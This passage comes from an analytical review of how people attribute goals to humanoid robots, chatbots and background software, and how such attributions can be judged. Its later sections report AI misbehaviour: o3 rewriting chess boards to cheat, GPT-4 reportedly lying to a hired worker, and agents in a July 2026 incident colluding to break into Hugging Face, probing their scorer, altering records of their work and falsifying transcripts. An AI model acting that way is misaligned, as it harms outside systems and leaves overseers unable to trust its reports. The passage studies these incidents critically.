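Researchers can also measure goal attribution by having people choose between a goal and a mechanism as explanations for the same action. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, made 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot, and wrote two sentences for each. One sentence explained iCub's behavior by a mental state, such as desire or curiosity, and the other by a mechanical cause, such as calibration or a malfunction. People moved a slider towards the sentence they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

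The 106 Italian speakers averaged 40.73, a slight lean towards mechanistic explanations. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that this is significantly above zero, but a handful of mental explanations from each person would be enough to produce that result. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, about 70% scored below the midpoint and 30% above it. Their individual answers also tended towards the ends of the scale, so a typical person chose a mental explanation for some stories and a mechanistic one for others, rather than treating iCub as slightly intentional throughout.

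iCub looked the same and kept the same expression in every story, so its face can't explain why the average score ranged from 10 for one story to 78 for another. The presence of a person seems to have made a difference, since the published scores average about 50 for the 13 stories that include a person and about 35 for the 21 that do not. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary stories, but they tested whether answers to similar stories rose and fell together, which would not reveal a difference in averages. The stories also differed in what the robot did and how the sentences described it, so the person may not be the cause of the higher scores.

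The wording of the sentences makes it doubtful that a score of 50 marks the point where people are undecided between a goal and a mechanism. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences, without seeing the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the pairs. If a "mechanical" sentence still sounded slightly mental, it would attract some people who do see a goal, which would lower the score.

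The scale also forces people to trade one explanation off against the other. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which describes a later version of the method, acknowledges that the two may not be opposites. Dennett's chess player, for example, knows the machine is following a program but still predicts its moves from its aim. A person who thinks iCub is running a search routine *in order to* find the ball has no sensible way to show that on the slider.

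The test has a more serious gap for the third step because it cannot compare iCub with a machine that has no face. Many of the mental explanations mention where the robot is looking or that it is surprised, which would make no sense for a machine without eyes. Marchesi and colleagues tried a human version, but participants found it strange to explain a person's behaviour by the calibration of motors. The researchers did not intend to compare iCub with other agents, and their result supports only the claim that people sometimes explain a humanoid's behaviour by mental states when offered both mental and mechanical explanations.

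Ziemke, one of the researchers on the kitchen study, and other co-authors complain that scientists often confuse folk psychology, theory of mind and the intentional stance when they study robots. The confusion matters here because these experiments measure different things. The duck and the truck measure what people predict, the kitchen scenes measure which attributions they will accept, and the slider measures which explanation they prefer. A robot can therefore score close to a person on one measure and close to a computer on another without either result being wrong.

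### Different bodies, same partner

If a humanlike body has a strong effect, changing it should change how people treat the robot. In *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot's Embodiment*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2007) had 62 people in Kyoto play the code-breaking game Mastermind with a robot's help. Some played with iCat, a 38-centimetre desktop robot with an animated face, and others with Robovie II, which is about three times as tall and has arms that move much like a person's. After eight minutes, the participants had to switch the robot off with a dial, knowing that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

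People hesitated for about the same time with both robots and rated them equally alive. They looked at iCat more, presumably because of its face, but rated Robovie as more intelligent, although both gave advice of the same quality. In an earlier experiment, Bartneck and colleagues had varied the advice, and people hesitated much longer before switching off a robot that played well than one that played badly. The researchers suggest that a robot's behaviour may matter more than its body for how alive it seems.

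The comparison between bodies is weaker than it looks, because both robots had some kind of face and both pleaded aloud not to be switched off. A sentence such as "You are not going to switch me off, are you?" expresses a wish so plainly that it could mask the effect of an arm or an eyebrow. Hesitation also doesn't measure whether people attribute goals to a robot, since someone might pause out of pity or for fear of breaking the laboratory's equipment.

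Brain imaging also shows a difference between human partners and machines, whether robots or computer programs. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a review, describes an experiment in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Only the human partner activated the areas that people use to think about other minds. Thellman and colleagues doubt a similar conclusion from another source because it came from rock-paper-scissors, a game too simple to reveal much about how people interpret an opponent. Such results concern the mental effort people make during a task, and expecting a machine to pursue a goal can take little effort.

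Culture may limit how far any of these findings apply. Freire and colleagues describe work by Spatola in which people judged whether mental, human or spiritual interpretations of scenes with robots were plausible. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more thought to the robots but no more emotion, while Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more emotion but no more thought. Most of Levin's evidence comes from students at one American university, and participants in Kyoto might distinguish people from machines differently.

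### Software that answers back

Chatbots can make the same pleas as robots, but they have no bodies. The best-known early example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist with simple scripted replies. Users read understanding and empathy into it, and researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for seeing more of a mind in a program than its workings justify. ELIZA had no face or voice, so even very limited text was enough to give people the impression of a mind.

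Freire and colleagues explain why words are such a strong cue. Descartes thought that the ability to arrange words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could have it. Until recently, this was a sensible rule for everyday life, since anyone who could hold a varied conversation was a person. Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, can now hold such conversations too, but people still habitually treat conversation as a sign of thought. Knowing that a chatbot is a program may not stop them from responding to it as if it had a human mind.

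The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent fades quickly with ELIZA but survives with a modern chatbot. Freire and colleagues reply that chatbots can become less accurate over long conversations, which might spoil the impression, and that a chatbot that sustained it would only strengthen the ELIZA effect. How long the impression lasts does not establish whether it is accurate.

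Chatbots also produce sentences that express goals. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, examined 2,000 replies from ChatGPT and the answers of several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to 100 of the researchers' own prompts. They found 17 kinds of humanlike behaviour, including statements of intention, such as needing to approach something with care, and claims about what the chatbot can or cannot agree to do. The models often answered direct questions about feelings with a disclaimer, so the researchers also used role play and indirect questions.

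This is evidence about the cues, not about how people respond to them. It also can't show how common the cues are, because the researchers picked half of the 2,000 replies for containing words like "I" and "you", and they admit to interpreting the replies generously. For instance, they counted "I see" as a reference to having a body. Most of the goals in their examples are small and concern the next few lines of the conversation. A user who believes a chatbot wants to help her with a letter has attributed a goal to it, but that goal is far less worrying than wanting to avoid being switched off.

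Politeness towards computers is also weak evidence that people attribute goals to them. In studies that Baker and colleagues cite, people applied social norms to computers after very little interaction with them. But as Levin and colleagues argued in 2011, it is hard to tell whether someone who does this has any particular idea about the machine. People say "thank you" to a voice assistant for the same reason they say "sorry" to a chair, and they don't think the chair has goals.

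### Consciousness and goals

Researchers who survey chatbot users often ask whether they think the chatbot is conscious. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming as evidence that at least some users see consciousness in AI. Those users may not attribute goals to it, since people can attribute either without the other.

In early 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and 135 people who did not use it. The users came from an online forum for Replika enthusiasts, who probably see more in their chatbots than most people do. The non-users read a description of the chatbot and imagined having one. Both groups answered separate sets of questions about experience, consciousness, agency and human likeness. The agency questions covered the properties of an active agent in general, so we could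 not tell even from a high score what users think Replika is trying to achieve.

Replika is also a poor example of faceless software. It can talk aloud and appears as an animated figure, so its users have several of the cues that, according to the argument's second step, only robots provide. A smart speaker such as Google Home is a better example because it has a voice but no face. Guingrich and Graziano report that Garg and Sengupta interviewed 18 families and studied their conversations with Google Home. Children saw it as capable of thoughts and emotions, and regarded it as one of the family more than the adults did. This shows that a voice can be enough for some children, but the sample is too small to show how often.

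Conversation can also direct attention to the wrong agent, as a change to Replika in 2023 shows. Italian regulators imposed sanctions because children might see the chatbot's sexual content, and the company, Luka, removed that content for everyone. Users who had enjoyed romantic role play now found the chatbot calling their suggestions gross. Many felt that its personality had changed, and for some it was like a break-up. The company had changed the chatbot to satisfy a regulator, but users heard the new responses from a companion that had seemed fond of them the day before. Some users surely blamed Luka as well, but describing the change as one of personality leaves out the company's goal, which would best predict how the chatbot would change next.

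The evidence on chatbots therefore counts against any version of the asymmetry claim that covers all software. People can attribute understanding, and sometimes feelings, to a machine that has text or a voice but no body. But researchers need to ask about goals separately, preferably with predictions like those about the duck and the truck, to find out whether people attribute more goals to a chatbot or to a humanoid robot.

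### Software nobody talks to

None of these experiments tested software that runs in the background. The computers in Levin's studies come closest, but participants read about each one by name and then considered a specific task with objects they could see. The 2006 computer also had a camera and a device for lifting things. Someone whose loan application goes through an automated check isn't given a description of the software like this. If people attribute few goals to a computer even in Levin's studies, they might attribute fewer to software they never encounter directly, or attribute its effects to the bank.

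Recommendation algorithms are a useful test because people notice what they produce. A user of a video site can easily form a view about what its algorithm "wants", such as to please her or to keep her on the site. A researcher could adapt the toy problem to find out which goal people attribute to the algorithm. For weeks, a user watches cookery videos to the end and gives them high marks. Then she starts watching videos about celebrity feuds to the end but gives them the lowest marks. Someone who expects the site to suggest more feuds thinks the algorithm wants to keep her watching, while someone who expects more cookery thinks it wants to please her.

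Such a test would need a third answer for people who think the algorithm only repeats whatever is popular and has no goal. It would also need a question about whose goal it is. "It wants to keep me watching" may be a statement about the algorithm or a complaint about the company, and as with Acme Corp., it can be hard to tell whether people are speaking in shorthand or literally attributing a goal. Both readings predict the same suggestions until the company changes its policy.

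Even a good score on this test would not be conclusive for a trading program, because the user of a video site sees new suggestions every day and has time to work out a pattern.

| Kind of machine | Cues present | Goals people attribute | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | A body, visible movement, usually a head or face, and often speech | Not clearly more than to a computer when people predict what it will do, unless they have watched it make choices. About as many as to a person when a caption supplies the goal | Moderate. Several direct comparisons, but mostly small samples, with most of the predictions from one research group |
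| Conversational software | Words, including stated intentions, and sometimes a voice or an animated figure | Some users see understanding, feelings or consciousness. Which goals they see is unclear | Fair for seeing some kind of mind, weak for goals |
| Background software | Effects only, such as a price change, a refused loan or a list of suggestions | Unknown | No direct test in these experiments. Named computers with a described task are the nearest substitute |

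## How to tell when goals are over-attributed or under-attributed

In most of Levin's experiments, people expected slightly more goal-directed behaviour from a robot than from a computer. This difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the robot might be more goal-directed.

Three standards for judging whether a goal attribution is correct are precise enough to apply to the robot in the lobby and the shipping program. They sometimes give different results, so whether someone has over-attributed or under-attributed goals can depend on the standard used.

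### Whether the goal improves predictions

By Dennett's standard, people are right to attribute a goal to a machine if doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Whether it helps depends on what other ways of predicting the behaviour they have, and this varies from person to person. A visitor who has watched a lobby robot greet one person might say that it wants to welcome people, and correctly predict that it will greet her too. The receptionist has seen the routine hundreds of times and can predict each blink from the movement before it, so attributing a goal doesn't improve his predictions. It would also mislead him in unusual cases, such as when the robot waves at an empty room, because a robot that wanted to welcome people wouldn't do that.

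Attributing a goal works better for the shipping program. A clerk who knows only about the Friday deadline can predict that the program will search for another route if the railway refuses. Even the programmers might find it easier to predict this from the deadline than by tracing the code, as with Dennett's chess computer.

An experimenter who uses this standard therefore has to decide what participants know and how they could predict the machine's behavior without attributing a goal to it. The experimenter then has to compare the predictions made with and without a goal to what the machine does. Some predictions should be about new circumstances, because a script and a goal can both fit everything the machine has done so far.

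### Whether the machine would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The paper uses the example of a rock in a pipe to explain why producing the right result isn't enough. A rock that happens to be the right size can block the pipe as well as any valve, but it isn't trying to, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

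Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the opposite way three times out of four. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had enough tries to learn about the ice, should start choosing left. A mouse that simply has a habit of going right will keep going right.

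By this standard, the lobby robot is not an agent, because it would go on waving even if waving started to drive visitors away. Its owners would probably change the script, though, and Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar complication with a thermostat. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat will not adapt, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Most AI systems trained by trial and error are like the thermostat once their training ends, because they keep the same policy unless someone retrains them.

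Dennett's standard and the causal one can therefore give different results for the same remark. Someone who says that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees is right by Dennett's standard, but by the causal standard that goal belongs partly to the thermostat's designers. Likewise, a visitor who says that the lobby robot wants her to feel welcome may be wrong about the robot, though the company that installed it may want roughly that.

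The shipping program is a harder case than it first looked, because the description of what it did when the port closed doesn't show whether it plans. One version might work out a new route from current timetables whenever a booking fails. Another might go down a fixed list of carriers, with rail at the end. Both would book rail freight when the port closes. But suppose repairs slow the trains so that parcels arrive on Monday, after the deadline, and the program receives the new timetable. The version that plans would stop booking rail, while the version with the list would still book it. Only the version that plans is an agent independently of its programmers.

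Specialists can also overlook a goal. Everitt and other researchers had proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. By the causal standard, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although the diagram in the original proposal seemed to rule this out.

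### How far a goal beats chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. The measure compares two ways of predicting a system's choices. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it favours options that serve a particular goal and is otherwise as random as possible. Because a system can pursue a goal badly, the second method uses whatever level of reliability best fits the system's choices, rather than assuming that it always succeeds.

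In the simplest case, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Each prediction earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in a share *p* of cases, the goal's advantage over chance is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, this is

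0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The score is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. In an example worked through by MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, so going from 80% to 100% more than triples the score.

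A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, since it avoids the cheese as reliably as the other mouse seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. A study of goal attribution would need the sign, because people who say this mouse wants the cheese are wrong.

The lobby robot's score on this measure depends heavily on exactly how the goal is stated. Suppose the robot gives its greeting once a minute all day, and a visitor is there in half of those minutes. If the goal is to greet visitors and keep still otherwise, the robot does the right thing half the time and scores 0, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable. If the goal is only that every visitor gets a greeting, the same robot scores 0.35, because this goal predicts the greeting perfectly when a visitor is there and no better than chance when the lobby is empty.

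If the "goal" is the sequence of movements itself, the robot gets the highest possible score, as any machine with a fixed routine would. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative for this reason. Researchers using the measure can also miss a goal entirely if they don't record the outcome the system is pursuing.

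Suppose the shipping program can send each parcel by road or rail, but only one of the two will arrive by Friday, and which one varies. A program that picks the right one 90% of the time scores 0.37 per parcel. Scores add up over choices, so ten such parcels would give 3.7. Comparing the program with a robot would require matching the number of choices and the number of options.

But if the road is always faster, a program that can only book lorries gets the full 0.69, the same as one that plans. This is the same problem as with the rock in the pipe. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the conditions in which a system has been running, and suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from accidental ones. They also object that the earlier definition gives only a yes or no answer, which can depend on how researchers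 label the parts of their diagram. The two papers have two authors in common, and their methods are better used together.

A machine that reaches an easy goal gives less evidence of pursuing it than one that reaches a hard goal. When MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a grid beside a cliff, perfect play scored 37.8 on their measure of goal-directedness if only one square counted as the goal and 16.8 if three did, though the score rose slightly, to 18.9, with four. Similarly, if almost any route would get a parcel delivered by Friday, punctual deliveries are little evidence of what the program choosing the routes is aiming for. Deliveries made despite obstacles are more informative, but customers don't see the obstacles. Customers also couldn't calculate the score by watching, because that requires running the program, or others like it, in its surroundings.

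### False alarms and misses

Once researchers have a standard, they can count each over-attribution as a false alarm and each under-attribution as a miss. If the asymmetry claim is right, they should find many false alarms for humanoid robots and many misses for software.

Testing this requires more than counting the misses for software. For each kind of machine, the table uses invented figures for 50 goal-directed machines and 50 scripted ones, and it shows two possible results for software.

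| Kind of machine | Goal-directed machines that people say have a goal | Scripted machines that people say have a goal | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 10% | 50% |
| Software, if people are reluctant | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Software, if people are guessing | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% |

People miss half of the goal-directed programs in both versions, but for different reasons. In one version, they are reluctant and want more evidence before they attribute a goal to software. They can still tell goal-directed programs from scripted ones as well as they can with robots, and their sensitivity score, the statistic that Looser and Wheatley used for blended faces, is 1.28 for both kinds of machine. In the other version, people are guessing, and their sensitivity is 0 because they can't see anything that distinguishes the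 programs.

Reluctance and guessing also call for different remedies. Warning reluctant people that software can have goals might reduce their misses without adding many false alarms. The same warning would lead people who are guessing to suspect every program, scripted or not. A record of what each program did would help them more. The evidence so far on background software suggests that guessing is at least as likely a problem as reluctance.

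The number of errors also depends on how common goal-directed machines are. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs have a goal, and that people judge them with the reluctant group's error rates. They will recognise 5 of the 10 and wrongly attribute goals to 9 of the other 90, making 14 attributions when only 10 programs have a goal. Researchers could report this as over-attribution if they counted the attributions, or as under-attribution if they counted the 5 misses.

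Some mistakes are neither simply over-attribution nor simply under-attribution, because the person is right that a machine has a goal but wrong about which one. For example, a user might think a video site is trying to please her when it is trying to keep people watching. An owner who thinks her frozen computer wants to annoy her, by contrast, has only raised a false alarm. Researchers would have to count the user's mistake separately, or count it as both a miss of the real goal and a false alarm for the other one.

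### A fair test of both kinds of machine

None of the experiments described so far reports false alarms and misses for both humanoid robots and software. Levin's studies compare people's predictions about humanoid robots with their predictions about software, not with what the machines would have done. The iCub stories don't include software.

A proper test could use machines the researchers built themselves, so they know which ones pursue a goal. One program might plan how to get a parcel to an office by noon, while a second would replay a recording of the first one's actions. The researchers could run each program both in a humanoid robot that carries the parcel and on a server that books couriers, which makes four machines. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell the planner from the recording. The researchers would then close a corridor or cancel a courier, show participants what the machine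 did next, and ask them to predict what it would do after another change.

Participants should see only what people normally see of each machine, which for the server might be a few delivery notices. A second group could read the server's full record. If this group missed far fewer of the server's goals than the first, the main problem would be a lack of evidence. If they still attributed fewer goals to the server than to the robot after seeing the same behaviour from both, the main problem would be reluctance to attribute goals to the server.

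### Reading goals into language models

Specialists know far more about AI systems than a visitor to a lobby knows about a robot, but they disagree about how to avoid over- or under-attributing goals to these systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on whether language models "scheme", that is, secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, take the risk seriously but argue that much of the evidence could not show whether models scheme.

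"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and such stories convinced many people that apes could form phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, had signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs of begging for an orange.

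Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in a well-known story about GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The model supposedly hired a worker online and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did, which might show only that models follow instructions.

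They also argue that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down may waver between the two instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way after reading that another is better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

But following an instruction can be a way of pursuing a goal. If a model is told to make money and trades on inside information, attributing the goal of making money to it predicts its behaviour well. Summerfield and colleagues mainly ask where the goal came from and whether the model would pursue it without such a prompt. They compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour as a gangster on stage is little evidence of what he will do at home. Much of their criticism therefore concerns attributing the wrong goal, or too lasting a goal, to systems that may well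 be goal-directed in the situation they are in.

When researchers had models play chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But they object that the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, since a model can simply play a bad move.

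Summerfield and colleagues argue that letting the stakes influence how people read evidence of scheming leads to groupthink. Others might say researchers should accept weak evidence because missing scheming could be catastrophic. Most of this disagreement goes away if people separate how they act from what they believe. A company can restrict a model's access to its network because there is a 2% chance that the model is scheming, while its researchers go on reporting the chance as 2%.

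In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terminology was widespread and growing in work on language models. They say that even people with advanced technical expertise anthropomorphise automatically. This makes it plausible that experts over-attribute goals to models, but counting words can't show how often they do, because a phrase like "the model knows" may be a mistake or a convenient abbreviation. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that such terms are often useful.

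Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn about the opposite error, concluding too readily that a model lacks an ability. Their paper concerns abilities such as grammar and analogy, not goals. They observe that researchers readily say that a good result doesn't prove a model has an ability, but much less often say that a bad result doesn't prove it lacks one. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

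Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake *auxiliary oversight*, because the models failed for some reason other than lacking the ability, and the testers overlooked it. A second mistake, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way.

Both mistakes have counterparts in judgements about goals. If the railway's website rejects the shipping program's booking form, the parcel will be late even though the program was aiming for Friday, and someone who looks only at the late parcel will miss that goal. It would also be a mistake to say that the program can't want anything because it only searches timetables, since all three standards concern how a system behaves or would behave, not whether it thinks as people do.

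Both papers call for better experiments, but they differ on what to assume in the meantime. Summerfield and colleagues favour parsimony, which means avoiding explanations that involve complex mental processes when something simpler would do. Millière and Rathkopf doubt that people can correct one bias by entrenching another. Parsimony sets a higher bar for attributing goals, so without better evidence, choosing it means risking more misses to reduce false alarms (see the table of errors).

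Evaluators have since tried to describe incidents on common scales. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, grades misbehaviour by AI agents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and on what it did to avoid detection. This makes incidents easier to compare than separate anecdotes, but it can't provide an error rate. Graders must also decide whether an agent acted "knowingly", which is the kind of judgement that Summerfield and colleagues worry about.

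### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

Many of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise used invented scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had scripted the attack. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

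OpenAI and METR both attributed a goal to the agents but disagreed about what it was. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, while METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their answers worked.

The best reason for METR's view is that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they wanted the scorer to pass them anyway. They believed the scorer would also check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built such a check.

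The two goals lead to different predictions, like the duck and the truck after the toys swap places. Agents that only wanted the answers could have stopped once they had them, but agents that wanted to pass and thought the answers would not be enough had a reason to study the scorer and to look for ways to alter the records of their own work, which they did. To predict this, an observer has to attribute both a goal and a false belief to the agents, which is the full intentional stance.

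METR's conclusion is less certain than an experimental result. The investigators relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which, as Summerfield and colleagues warn, may not fully reflect what determines a model's actions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. The argument based on what the agents did after they had the answers depends less on whether their written reasoning is accurate.

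A quotation from a single agent is weaker evidence. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risk, but kept using the access it had gained. This fits an agent that wanted to pass a test rather than do damage. But there were about 700 attacking agents, so someone could probably find quotations that fit several other goals.

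The causal standard suggests a more direct test. In a sealed copy of the same environment, researchers could tell half the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answers, and tell the other half nothing. If the agents were trying to pass, the informed ones should submit their answers and leave the scorer alone. If they investigate the scorer as much as the uninformed ones do, METR's explanation is wrong or incomplete. This comparison would also provide the kind of control condition Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

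The share of agents that joined the attack, 700 out of 1,200 (58%), can't replace such a test. The formula for the mouse doesn't apply here because nobody knows how often agents without this goal would attack a company in the same situation.

Even if we knew what the agents were after, we would still not know where that goal came from. METR has asked AI companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. This fits Kenton and colleagues' point that thermostats and trained systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. If OpenAI's training rewarded high scores however the agents achieved them, anyone predicting what its next agents will do should look at the training as well as the agents.

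## What makes a machine seem threatening

The fourth step of the argument is that how threatening a machine seems depends on the goals people attribute to it. If so, a machine should seem more threatening when people think it is pursuing something at their expense, and its looks should matter only if they change the goals people see in it. For example, someone who reads about the attack on Hugging Face may find the agents less frightening after learning that they were probably only trying to pass a test, or more frightening because they went so far for so little. But she may also be frightened without having any idea what they were trying to do.

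### Climate change has no villain

The psychologist Dan Gilbert (2006) argued in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* that people weren't panicking about climate change because human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features: somebody intends them, they offend people's moral feelings, they are about to happen, and they arrive suddenly. He thinks terrorism has these features and climate change lacks them.

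Gilbert's joke that global warming "lacks a mustache" combines two claims, that people react more strongly to harm somebody intends and that they react more strongly to a villain they can picture. His main example supports only the claim about intention. Anthrax kills almost nobody in a typical year, while influenza kills 250,000 to 500,000 people, but he thinks people worry more about anthrax because it means an attack. Anthrax spores have no face, and people can fear an attack with no idea who might carry it out.

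Anthrax and influenza also differ in ways that have nothing to do with intention. Influenza comes back every year, and most people know someone who has recovered from it. A fair comparison would keep the damage the same and change only whether somebody meant it. Gilbert comes close to this when he imagines that lightning, rather than terrorists, had sent two planes into a New York skyscraper. He thinks few people would remember the date, but this is only a guess. People also have a good reason to treat the two events differently, because attackers who succeed once may try again and find a way round the new defences, which lightning can't do.

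If Gilbert is right about intention, a program without a face can alarm people as long as they believe it is trying to harm them. This fits the fourth step. His other three features fit it less well, because they could leave people calm about a program whose goal they understand perfectly. Suppose a supermarket's pricing program trims its discounts by a fraction of a penny each week. Customers may know that it is trying to get more money out of them, but it breaks no taboo, poses no immediate danger and works very gradually. Gilbert illustrates gradual change with a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks without anyone noticing.

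### Robots that do things better than people

Experiments on robots separate kinds of threat that Gilbert treats together. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues asked about the threat to jobs, resources and safety separately from the threat to human identity.

Researchers made four versions of a four-minute documentary about robots and analysed the answers of 311 Americans, who each watched one version. Each version included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android that copies the hair, skin and clothes of its human engineer, or NAO, a humanoid robot that is obviously a machine. The robot always described how it could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems. In two versions, viewers also heard that the new generation of robots could do these things better than people.

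Afterwards, viewers rated the threat from robots in general on a scale from 1 to 7 and their support for robotics research on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Robot in the film | What viewers heard about its ability | Threat to jobs, resources and safety | Threat to human identity | Support for robotics research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Better than people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Humanoid | Better than people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
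| Android | No comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid | No comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

When viewers heard that robots could outperform people, those who saw the android rated both threats higher than those who saw the humanoid, by at least half a standard deviation, which is a moderate difference. Ratings for the two robots were similar when viewers heard no comparison. Hearing the claim made no clear difference to viewers who saw the humanoid.

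In a pilot study, 85 other people watched only the interviews and rated the two robots about equally capable of the physical and mental tasks, so perceived ability probably doesn't explain why viewers worried more about the android. Some of the worry also doesn't require the robot to have goals. For example, viewers rated the statement that the increased use of robots is causing job losses, which could happen because employers want to save money.

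Yogeeswaran and colleagues give goals a larger role in their own explanation. They suggest that people may remember films in which androids fight humans, but assume that a more mechanical robot will stay under human control. If so, the android's looks would make people think of a hostile goal, as the fourth step requires. The researchers did not ask viewers what they thought either robot wanted, so this explanation is untested.

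Both machines in the experiment were humanlike. Yogeeswaran and colleagues expect that a robot resembling an appliance would not threaten human identity, however well it performed, but they did not test one.

### Robots that could pass for people

An android might also seem threatening because people could mistake it for a human. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, tested this idea with photographs of mechanical robots, humanoids and androids. The mechanical robots included a four-legged machine used at the Fukushima nuclear plant and a snake-shaped robot. The humanoids had a head and two legs but visible machinery, and the androids looked like people.

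Research on humanlike robots often focuses on how eerie they seem. The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that a machine will seem eeriest when it looks almost but not quite human. Ferrari and colleagues instead studied what damage people expected such robots to do.

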